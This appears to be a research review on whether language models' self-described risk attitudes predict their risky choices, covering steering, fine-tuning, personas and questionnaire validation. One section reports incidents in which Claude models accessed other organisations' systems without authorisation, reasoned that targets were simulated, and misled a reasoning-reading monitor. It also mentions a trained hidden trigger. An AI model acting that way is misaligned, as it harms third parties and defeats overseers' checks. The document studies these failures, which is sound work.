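Haiku departed from its own stated rule and figures in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%), compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek. All but one of Haiku's departures were too passive under the rule. Wang calls this a risk-averse bias, and it may partly be one, but the rule is a crude guide to good poker. When a player can stay in the hand without paying, the pot odds are zero, so a player following the rule would raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. A player may decline to raise because they expect to win more money that way, rather than because they dislike uncertainty.

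In a further comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced these departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so an instruction could reduce some of the passivity. Someone who asked Haiku how it decides when to raise might well get the rule, and would then expect it to play more boldly than it does.

### Stated beliefs in the 2026 incidents

A model's stated reason can also fail to explain its action when the stakes are real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, far longer than the other tasks in this section.

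In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents by saying that Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It instead pointed to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

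The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. During the run, it clearly described the evidence in front of it as real in about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

Anthropic then edited the record of the run and let the model continue. At one decision point, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without those signs. If its stated belief had controlled its actions, changing that belief should have changed how often it did this. Mythos 5 did abandon its original plan after an unambiguous message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

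Momentum may explain part of this. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. These reminders came from a user, but if a model's own commitments fade in the same way, a promise made at the start of a long run may have little influence by the end.

In the other incidents, one model recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission, and another stopped once it realised the systems were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed that moment. In a simulated reconstruction, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know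 how they would behave on real systems.

The incidents don't contradict the poker result, because Wang compared a decision with the action that carried it out, while Anthropic examined a belief that seemed to justify the action. The incidents also don't show how often agents behave this way, since Anthropic found only these four in a search of about 481 million records. Anthropic had not given the models a risk questionnaire beforehand.

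A model can sincerely prefer to avoid danger and still act dangerously if it persuades itself that there is none. Questionnaires about willingness to take risks don't test for this, and reading the model's explanations may not help either. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

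## Do self-description and risky choice have the same source inside a model?

In small models without special training, self-description and risky choice seem to have largely separate sources. By altering such a model's internal activity, researchers can change how bold it says it is without changing how many cards it turns over in a risk-taking task, and they can change the number of cards with little effect on how it describes itself. But training can link the two. Models trained to choose risky options have later called themselves risk-seeking without being trained to say so. All of this evidence comes from single decisions, not from agent runs.

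### Three explanations for the gap

Comparing a model's answers with its choices shows that they differ, but not why. Kocielnik and colleagues describe three explanations that fit the same results:

- **Separate representations.** The model uses one pattern of internal activity to describe its risk-taking and another to choose, so a change in one leaves the other alone.
- **A shared representation.** A single pattern underlies both, but the model converts it into a rating in one way and into a choice in another.
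- **An effect of the prompts.** A questionnaire and a card game put the model in such different states that comparing its responses reveals little about what it represents.

If self-description and risky choice rely on separate representations, better wording may never make a questionnaire a good predictor of a model's choices. If the representations are shared, a better question might predict those choices. If the gap between answers and choices comes from differences in the prompts, matching the prompts more closely should narrow it.

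Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, support the view that the measures are to blame. They gave 56 models personality and risk measures, including both self-reports and behavioural tasks, and concluded that response biases shaped the answers more than traits did. A measure's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on how many of its items were worded so that the trait and the bias would push the answer in opposite directions. For example, a model that answers 6 to everything looks consistently bold if every item describes a risk, but inconsistent if half the items describe caution. Every DOSPERT item describes a risk, so the questionnaire can't distinguish a bold model from one that gives high ratings to everything.

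### How the steering study works

In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the models' internal computations. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to shift the output in a chosen direction.

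To extract a vector, the researchers usually recorded a model's activations under two contrasting conditions, such as when it was told to take maximum risks and when it was told to be extremely cautious. They averaged the activations in each condition and subtracted one average from the other. Suppose a toy model has only two activations, which average (3, 1) under the risk-taking instruction and (1, 1) under the cautious one. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1.

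The researchers then added the vector at every second layer through roughly the middle half of the network:

new activations = old activations + dose × *σ* × vector

Here *σ* is how much the model's activations normally vary along that direction (their standard deviation), so a dose of 1 is a comparable push in every model. If *σ* is 0.5 in the toy model, a dose of 1 adds (0.5, 0). The researchers also ran each test with the vector subtracted, and measured the size of the effect as the difference between the two results, which they call the swing.

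The researchers could add the same vector inside a model while it answered a questionnaire and, separately, while it played a game. Keeping the activities separate prevented one from priming the other, which had happened in the group's earlier prompting study.

The four models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model stated in advance how many of 32 cards it would turn over in the card task and how many times it would pump in the balloon task. The questionnaires were DOSPERT and a 44-item Big Five inventory. Based on studies of people, the researchers computed a risk score from the Big Five answers, counting extraversion and openness as signs of risk-taking and the other three traits as signs of caution.

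They made vectors in nine ways, using four sources.

| Source of the vector | Bold side of the contrast | Cautious side |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Turn as many cards as possible | Turn very few cards |
| The model's own choices | Card layouts on which the model turns many cards | Layouts on which it turns few |
| Risk descriptions | Someone who, for example, bets large sums | Someone who never gambles |
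| Personality descriptions | Someone outgoing, curious and careless | Someone reserved, conventional and organised |

The personality descriptions never mention risk. The vectors from the model's own choices use no written description, and the balloon task has separate versions of them.

Adding almost any vector disturbs a model a little, so the researchers also tested eight random vectors in each model at the same dose. They measured every swing in "control SDs", where one control SD is the standard deviation of the swings the random vectors caused. An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 control SDs from the random vectors' average. They also averaged each result over 20 variations, which changed the layers, the wording of the contrast, or an unrelated persona such as a makeup artist.

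### What each kind of vector changed

The table shows the median swing in control SDs. Positive figures mean more risk-taking, or more of it in the model's self-description.

| Source of the vector | Effect on the tasks | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
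| Personality descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Each cell in the results combines one way of making a vector, one model, and one task or questionnaire. Vectors from the two kinds of description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report cells but in none of the 40 behavioural cells. Vectors from the model's own choices passed in all 16 behavioural cells, but their typical effect on self-report was within the range of the random vectors. Vectors from task instructions passed in 11 of 16 behavioural cells and 24 of 32 self-report cells.

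One vector extracted from the model's own card choices shifted the log-odds of turning more than half the deck by 1.77, enough to raise a probability from 29% to 71%. In the balloon task, the same vector shifted the log-odds of choosing more than half the maximum number of pumps by only 0.09, enough to raise a probability from 49% to 51%. Across all the vectors extracted from the model's choices, only 7% of the effect carried over to the other task.

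These vectors therefore don't seem to represent a general appetite for risk. A model probably turns more cards when there are fewer losing cards or smaller penalties, so the vector may make it act as if the odds were better rather than make it more willing to gamble. That would explain why the vector barely changes how the model describes itself. This possibility weakens that result as evidence for separate representations, but it doesn't weaken the finding that descriptions failed to affect behaviour.

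Too low a dose does not seem to explain why the descriptions failed. When the researchers raised the dose eightfold, the average effect of the description vectors on behaviour still never exceeded 1.3 control SDs. A few individual cells did pass at higher doses, but some of them moved in the wrong direction. For example, Qwen became more cautious in the card task.

However, even at the highest dose, a vector made from descriptions of thrill-seekers changed self-report only about a fifth as much as the same text did as a prompt, so the prompts are a stronger test. With the prompts, the change in behaviour was typically about 15% of the combined change in behaviour and self-report, measured in log-odds. Even as prompts, then, the descriptions mainly change what a model says about itself, though they also have some effect on its choices.

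### Separate directions, but some shared processing

If one representation drove both outputs, vectors that change behaviour should point in much the same direction as vectors that change self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues measured this with the absolute cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. On average, it was 0.41 higher for pairs that changed the same output than for pairs that changed different outputs, which were nearly at right angles.

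Relabelling the vectors tested whether this grouping could be a coincidence. With only 21 possible groupings, the test could not give strong evidence in any single model, but the real grouping was the most clearly separated of the 21 in all four models.

They also removed from each vector any part it shared with vectors that moved the other output. In the toy model, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). The vectors that passed the threshold kept 92% to 102% of their average effect, so the small overlap between the two groups did not cause that effect.

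Task instructions seemed to be an exception, since they affected both outputs. To find out why, the researchers made twelve more vectors that captured surface features, such as large numbers, the vocabulary of the task and the format of a rating scale. One contrasted an instruction to turn many cards with an instruction to turn few. Neither instruction mentioned risk, yet this vector changed card play more than the vector from the command to take maximum risks did.

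After the researchers removed these surface features, task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), or 14% with a different way of averaging. The remaining effect no longer passed the threshold at any dose. The model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour, and the other three sources kept about 65% of their effect on self-reports. The instructions therefore seem to have changed behaviour mostly by telling the models to choose a large number. But players take more risk in this game by turning more cards, so removing the idea of "many cards" may also have removed part of a genuine instruction to take risks.

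Vectors that point in different directions can still depend on the same later processing. The researchers tested this by removing directions from the model's activations at every layer, rather than from the vector before adding it to the activations. Removing the directions associated with the model's own choices cut the effect of task instructions on self-report to 29% of its original size. The researchers report this link between self-report and choice but don't interpret it.

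A related test suggests that some of the shared processing has to do with giving a numerical answer rather than with risk. Removing the twelve surface features from the activations eliminated the effect of steering on self-report, while removing twelve random directions barely changed it. However, removing the surface features also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted their ability to answer.

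By combining vectors, the researchers could make a model report more caution while choosing more risk, or the reverse.

Separate representations fit these results best, but the other explanations remain possible. A shared representation could involve several directions that these vectors only partly captured. Adding the same vector in the questionnaire and the game also removes only one difference between them, because their prompts still differ. In the questionnaire, the model rates how well a statement fits it or how likely it is to do something, while in the game it chooses a number of cards.

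The behavioural tests were also narrow. Each model made a single decision in advance and never saw its cards or balloons, so nothing it did affected a later choice, and the results may not apply to agents. In the balloon task, the models assigned only about 4% of their probability to valid answers, compared with 98% in the card task, so the balloon results describe choices among answers the models would rarely have given. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models, so the results may not apply to those models either.

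### Models that can describe the choices they learned

Jan Betley and colleagues found a much closer link in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that consistently chose either the riskier or the safer option. The examples didn't identify the riskier option or describe the model. The researchers then asked the models about themselves in new sessions, without the examples. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Interpretability* that the models could report the tendency they had learned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes an exchange in which a model was asked about its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries and replied "Risk-seeking".

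Two other groups replicated this result in models nearer in size to those in the steering study. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to make risky choices. They then asked it, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). All of its test answers matched its training, even when the training had changed only a small component in one layer. By comparison, vectors from a model trained to write insecure code produced the matching answer only about 10% of the time.

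Some of the questions contained a hint. In one, the model was told that it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, and was asked to guess which way. Answering such a question in one word is also easier than completing a 30-item questionnaire.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, replicated the result in Gemma 3 12B and looked for its cause. They found that fine-tuning acted much like adding one steering vector. When they trained only a vector on the choices and left the rest of the model unchanged, the model again described itself in a way that matched the training. They suggest that the learned vector matches a general representation of risk or safety that the model already had and used for many purposes. The words most closely associated with one of the safety vectors included "cautious"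 and "lowering", which fits this idea.

This is a counterexample to the steering study, because one vector affected both the model's hypothetical choices and its self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues found no such vector in theirs.

Even after training, a model's self-description does not always match its risky choices. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned this almost perfectly but could not reliably report that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had been more successful with a similar test earlier.

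Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can describe more detailed preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices made for 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights for five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The models then reported the weights in separate sessions. Their reports correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

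A model that correctly describes itself as risk-seeking may have some access to the process behind its choices, or its training may have taught it both to choose riskily and to call itself risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. If it is the second, the description could become wrong if something else, such as a new prompt, later changed the model's choices.

### How both findings can hold

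The training data may explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues trained their model on risky or safe choices in many scenarios, and the simplest thing those choices have in common is a general tendency towards risk or safety. Kocielnik and colleagues took each vector from a model's own choices in a single game, so the vectors could change behaviour by capturing something specific to that game.

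Choices may also influence self-description more than self-description influences choices. Betley and colleagues found that changing a model's choices also changed its self-description, but the description vectors in the steering study did not change choices. The task instructions fit this pattern too, since they still affected questionnaire answers after losing most of their effect on behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen an otherwise weak link.

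Another possibility is that Kocielnik and colleagues missed some effects of steering because they added their vectors only in the middle layers. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, each time keeping the chosen gamble and replacing the other. They used these choices to find a vector linked to the gambles the model preferred. Adding it changed the model's choices in other gambles, most strongly at layer 39, near the end of the network. It also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 activities were, such as bungee jumping, most strongly at layer 8. But these ratings don't measure how willing the model says it is to do the activities.

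Accurate self-description may also need more training, or a larger model, than good choices do. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on characters' preferences in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The table shows a 32-billion-parameter model at two points in its training on choices. It was never trained to describe them.

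| Correlation | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Intended preferences with the model's choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The model's choices with its self-report | 0.25 | 0.83 |

As the reports became accurate, the learned preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suspect that this shift let the model's existing mechanisms for describing things use them. In a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported its preferences badly, restricting training to the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate.

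Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 models that reported their preferences accurately and 32 that didn't. All 64 chose well. They measured how much each part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Models that choose equally well can therefore use some of the same processing for choice and self-description, or almost none. The preferences were about things like washing machines, so nobody yet knows whether the same is true of attitudes to risk.

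Most models in use have not had this kind of training, and their self-descriptions may be about AI systems in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give way to a user or break a rule in different situations. None of the nine tests measured a risk attitude. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

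Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions about that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour. The model was then partly describing what it used to do. A developer who trains a model to report its risk attitude accurately would therefore need to measure its choices again after the training.

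## Can an agent's risk attitude be set by describing it?

Describing a risk attitude in the prompt can change how much risk a model takes, sometimes by a lot. But the size of the change often doesn't match the wording, and researchers have rarely checked whether the change carries over to another task. The evidence comes from repeated games, simulated stock control and lotteries, so it doesn't show how a described attitude would affect an agent that writes code or manages files.

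### Predicting a model and controlling it

Suppose a model with no special instructions calls itself cautious, then turns 19 cards in the card task. When a developer tells it to be cautious, it turns four. The developer can make this model more cautious by instructing it, but can't predict its default behavior from its self-description. The instruction's success may show only that the model follows instructions, as it was trained to do.

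*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that assigning models a risk persona had a large effect on how they played a game about racing to develop AI, while people's measured risk aversion had almost no relationship with how often they made unsafe moves. People's risk aversion was measured before the game by their choices among paid gambles. That score measures a disposition, whereas the persona works as a "high-salience behavioural instruction", so the paper doesn't conclude that models have stronger risk preferences than people.

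A model may act out a risk attitude even where a real one wouldn't affect the best choice. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Whatever their attitude to risk, a bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to them. If the item is worth $50 to someone and the best rival bid is $45, they lose the auction by bidding $40 and miss a $5 gain. Bidding above $50 can only add wins in which they pay more than $50.

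Yet in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a risk-averse persona lowered models' average bids from 2.67 to 4.71 below the item's value, and a risk-seeking persona led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid 8.40 above it. The models may have associated "risk-averse" with low bids and "risk-seeking" with high ones, although the paper cautions that the changes in bids don't show what the models understood.

### Collecting rewards under threat

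*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, from November 2026, tested risk personas in a laboratory task with many more decisions. In each round, agents running on Llama-3.3-70B chose among nine locations. Location 1 gave 1 point, location 2 gave 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9. A predator attacked more often at the higher locations, and each attack took away 10 points. Agents played 120 rounds alone against two predators and had to learn the chance of an attack from experience. They could see all their earlier results, but every round began from the same position.

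The researchers gave each agent one of three personas, labelled averse, neutral and risky. The table shows results from the last 60 solo rounds and, for comparison, from 764 people who played the same game.

| Player | Average location | Rounds with an attack | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse persona | 3.11 | 14.5% | 7.7 |
| Neutral persona | 4.45 | 26.6% | 12.1 |
| Risky persona | 7.18 | 58.1% | 14.7 |
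| No persona | 4.26 | 23.8% | 11.6 |
| People | 4.94 | 32.7% | 11.4 |

The averse and risky personas were about four locations apart, three times the standard deviation among people. Agents without a persona were slightly more cautious on average than people, and varied about half as much as people did.

The personas changed behaviour, but not always in the way they described. Agents with the "averse" persona were told that the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff, which is the definition of risk neutrality. But they were the most cautious of the three groups and earned about half as much as the risky group. One possible reason is that they rarely went far enough forward to learn that the higher locations paid better.

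The researchers picked the three personas after trying eight descriptions on 50 agents each. Two of the eight described a cautious agent, one of them only mildly, as leaning towards the safer option. Under both, every agent stayed at location 1 in every round, where it could earn at most one point.

To compare the descriptions, the researchers fitted a risk parameter, *θ*, to each agent's choices:

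value of a location = chance of no attack × reward^*θ* − chance of attack × 10^*θ*

A risk-neutral agent has a *θ* of 1, and a risk-averse one has a lower *θ*. The reward at location 7 is 49 points, or 4.9 times the loss from an attack. An agent with a *θ* of 0.33 (the average for the averse persona) weighs that reward as only 1.7 times the loss, while one with a *θ* of 1.40 (the average for the risky persona) weighs it as 9.3 times the loss.

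The eight descriptions produced average *θ* values of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.57, 0.70, 1.40, 1.43 and 1.46. Bolder wording generally led to bolder choices, but none of the descriptions would have suited a developer who wanted a risk-neutral agent. Describing moderate risks as worthwhile had almost the same effect as using the boldest description. However, the fitting method capped *θ* at 1.5, which may have hidden differences between the boldest agents.

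These effects are much larger than those in the questionnaire studies, where personas changed self-reports but barely affected card play. The content of the personas may explain part of the difference. The earlier ones described self-control or a life story, while most of these described how the agent acts when a choice involves risk, which is close to an instruction. But descriptions based on the Big Five traits also moved the average *θ* from 0.07 to 0.92 in a smaller test, so other factors may matter too. The model and the game were also different. The researchers tested the personas only in this game, so nobody knows whether the risky agents would also have taken more risks elsewhere.

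### How a partner changes the choice

Each agent then played 60 rounds with a partner. Both chose a location privately, then went to the midpoint of their choices. The personas still had an effect, but a smaller one. When two risky agents were paired, their average choice fell from 7.18 alone to 6.93 together. When an averse agent was paired with a neutral one, the average rose from 3.72 to 4.14.

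Across all pairs, the more cautious agent moved 0.67 locations towards its partner on average, and the bolder one moved 0.36. Among people, the bolder player moved more, by 0.54 locations compared with 0.34 for the cautious player. An agent with a cautious persona may become bolder when it works with a bold one, although bolder choices also had higher payoffs in this game.

People also adjusted to each other from round to round. For each location separating the partners, a person moved about 0.37 locations closer in the next round, while an agent moved only 0.08. After each round, the agents divided credit or blame between themselves and their partner. When the researchers controlled for the distance between partners, these judgements were not significantly related to how much weight an agent gave its partner's preferences.

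### Risk profiles in stock control

*A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, tested agents in an inventory simulation. Unsold stock and unfilled orders carry over between rounds, which makes the simulation closer to an agent run. Agents were given a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking profile, or none. The risk-averse agents tended to hold as much stock as possible. The other three groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they focused on maximising their own profit.

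Holding a lot of stock lowers the risk of running out but raises the risk of tying up money in goods that don't sell. "Risk-averse" doesn't specify which risk to avoid, so a prompt usually has to. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, used a similar simulation and published their prompts. They instructed risk-averse agents to keep more stock and place larger orders earlier, and risk-seeking agents to keep stock low. The risk-averse agents did order more, but this is weak evidence that they had adopted a general attitude to risk, because their prompt had instructed them to do so.

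The simulation ran for 24 rounds with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer, each supplying the one before it. Small changes in customer demand tend to cause larger and larger changes in orders further up such a chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. The table shows the factor by which the variance had grown when it reached the manufacturer.

| Risk profile | Agents see only their own stock | Agents also see their supplier's stock |
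|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 54,216 | 378 |
| Risk-neutral | 109 | 6 |
| Risk-seeking | 246 | 112 |

The cautious agents produced by far the least stable supply chain. In one published round, customers wanted four units on average, but the retailer ordered 12, the wholesaler 60 and the distributor 112, and the manufacturer decided to produce 256. By then the wholesaler and the distributor had run out of stock and owed 36 and 160 units respectively. Each agent had instructions to avoid shortages at all costs, but the agents' large orders helped cause these shortages.

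### Prompts, examples, training and steering

Developers can also try to set a risk attitude without relying on a description. The table compares four methods that researchers have tested on small models.

| Method | Main result | Did it carry over to another task? |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | Large changes in questionnaire scores | Measured only on the questionnaire |
| Examples of choices in the prompt | No improvement | No effect to carry over |
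| Further training on choices | Close match to the target in new lotteries | Yes, to harder lotteries and two questionnaires |
| Steering vector based on the model's choices | Changed choices in other gambles | Yes, to risk ratings and written text |

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared the first three methods in six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study began with a 13-item questionnaire about financial risk, on which a score of 33 or more counts as high risk tolerance and 18 or less as low. Without a role, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7. It scored 44.6 in roles such as an aggressive trader and 15.9 in roles such as a retiree who can't afford losses. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no training in following instructions, varied much less, from 21.4 in the cautious roles to 31.2 in the bold ones. This fits the idea that role-play prompts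 work mainly because models are trained to follow instructions.

For the other two methods, the researchers replaced the description with a utility function and tried to make the models choose the option with the highest expected utility. A utility function is more precise than a verbal description. The researchers call an *r* of 0.71 "slight risk aversion", for example, but a chooser with that *r* would swap the 20-token gamble from the start of this report for a sure 1.8 tokens.

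Further training helped the models match the target's choices, but putting up to 40 of those choices in the prompt did not. The more effective training method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the target's choice over the alternative. After this training, the models matched 85% to 98% of the target's choices in new lotteries with two options, and 71% to 94% in those with four, where guessing would match 25%.

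Training on choices also changed how the models described themselves, as in Betley and colleagues' experiments. One target was strongly risk-seeking and would accept no fewer than 17.8 sure tokens in place of the 20-token gamble. Models trained on its choices gave the highest ratings for financial risk-taking on DOSPERT and the lowest for the danger of risky activities. Answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less, probably because the training lotteries were all about money. This narrow effect is a reason to doubt that training on lotteries would make an agent more careful with files.

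The fourth method is the steering that Zhu and colleagues applied to Gemma-2-9B. Besides the vector based on the model's choices between gambles, they tried one based on words for risk and safety and one based on the model's stated certainty equivalents. They tested each on four gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. The vector based on words had little effect on the model's choices, while the other two made the model bolder or more cautious, as intended.

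The vector based on choices shifted the model's risk ratings and also changed how it completed sentences about risky activities. When the researchers steered the model towards risk, it described stealing a cable TV connection as less serious than some other kinds of theft. However, choices and ratings responded most to steering at different layers, so a setting that works well for one might work less well for the other. The researchers didn't test the steered model in an agent run.

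### Telling an agent what you want, or showing it

A description can also fail because its writer can't express their own attitude to risk. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants' bonus could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. They then made 13 new choices themselves, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

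| What Claude had to work with | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Claude predicted 65% of a person's choices knowing nothing about them, 71% with written instructions, and 74% with past choices. The three-point gap between instructions and past choices is less than half a choice out of 13, but it looks larger when compared with the six points gained from instructions and the nine gained from past choices. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they came from the more difficult questions.

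Ellis and Huang's explanation is that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Claude's own instructions did about as well as the raw choices, so text can convey the necessary information. The people's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546, but length alone may not explain the difference. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it reached only 71% with its own instructions and 74% with Claude's.

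The gap was also wider for people whose preferences were harder to describe. Someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when both chances are divided by four. This switch violates expected-utility theory, so a simple statement such as "I avoid risk" can't predict both choices. People who never made such switches communicated about equally well through instructions and choices.

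Past choices helped Claude here, but examples in the prompt had not helped Wang, Li and Chen's much smaller models. The improvement was modest, and a standard utility formula fitted to the same 13 choices did just as well, at 75%. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so the study doesn't show that either kind of information would help an agent with a different task.

When people had to choose one method for their agent, and one was better for them, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from guessing. Giving an agent both kinds of information doesn't fully solve this problem. When the two implied different choices, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, so a poor description can override better evidence of what the person wants.

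## How can an evaluator check whether a risk questionnaire can be trusted?

An evaluator can trust a risk questionnaire for a particular use once its scores have predicted what models do in that kind of work, including on tasks that were not used to design it. No risk questionnaire appears to have passed such a test with agent runs. The study would be fairly simple to design, but it would need more models than most research has used. A good result would justify only some uses of the questionnaire.

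AI researchers often skip this kind of check. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. About 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. To compare results, 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

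### Name the behaviour and write questions about it

The evaluator should start by naming one behaviour in one setting. For an agent that maintains code, the evaluator could measure the share of deletions it makes without a backup when it could have made one. Without a named behaviour, the evaluator could count almost any result as a success. For example, if an agent always makes backups but spends its budget recklessly, the evaluator could cite whichever fact agrees with the questionnaire.

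The definition should include the stakes, because some models become more cautious as the sums grow. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a hedge fund manager who tests a model with a small sum before letting it run the whole portfolio. A model that was risk-neutral in the test could then be too cautious with the full amount.

The behaviour should also increase steadily with risk-taking, which success at a task often doesn't. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so both choose badly. Even a questionnaire that measured caution perfectly could have no correlation with good choices here, because the usual correlation coefficient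 only detects roughly straight-line relationships.

The next step is to write items about that action in that setting, such as "Before deleting a folder in this project, I will make a backup, even if it delays the work." General items about being careful leave the meaning of "careful" up to the model. Some items should describe caution and others boldness, so that a model that agrees with everything doesn't score as bold. The items also need to draw different answers from different models, or the questionnaire can't distinguish between them.

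An evaluator could save time with a ready-made set of items, but would still have to validate it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,376 multiple-choice items covering 28 tendencies, including risk aversion. GPT-4o wrote the items and labelled each with the range of levels of the tendency, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which a particular answer is correct. When GPT-5.1 judged the ranges without seeing these labels, it matched them exactly for 30.5% of the items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This agreement shows how similarly the two models interpret the items. The researchers point out that it doesn't measure any model's tendencies or predict its behaviour.

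### Repeat and reword the questions

The evaluator should ask each question many times, in several wordings and formats. Otherwise a chance answer, or a reaction to one phrase, can look like a risk attitude. Repeating the same wording can't remove what *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls item-specific errors, which come from the question itself, for example from confusing phrasing.

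Contreras tested 25 models using two formats of items written for the same tendencies. Some items asked the model to rate a statement about itself, and others described a situation and offered four responses. The models' scores barely changed from run to run, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. An evaluator who used only one format would have seen reliable scores and no sign that they depended on the format.

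### Measure behaviour separately, in at least two tasks

The evaluator should measure behaviour in a separate session from the questionnaire, because answering the questions can prime a model to act in line with its answers. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, the average correlation between Qwen3-235B's answers and its behaviour was 0.72 when both were measured in the same session and −0.14 when they were measured in separate ones. Only two of the eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive average correlation when the sessions were separate.

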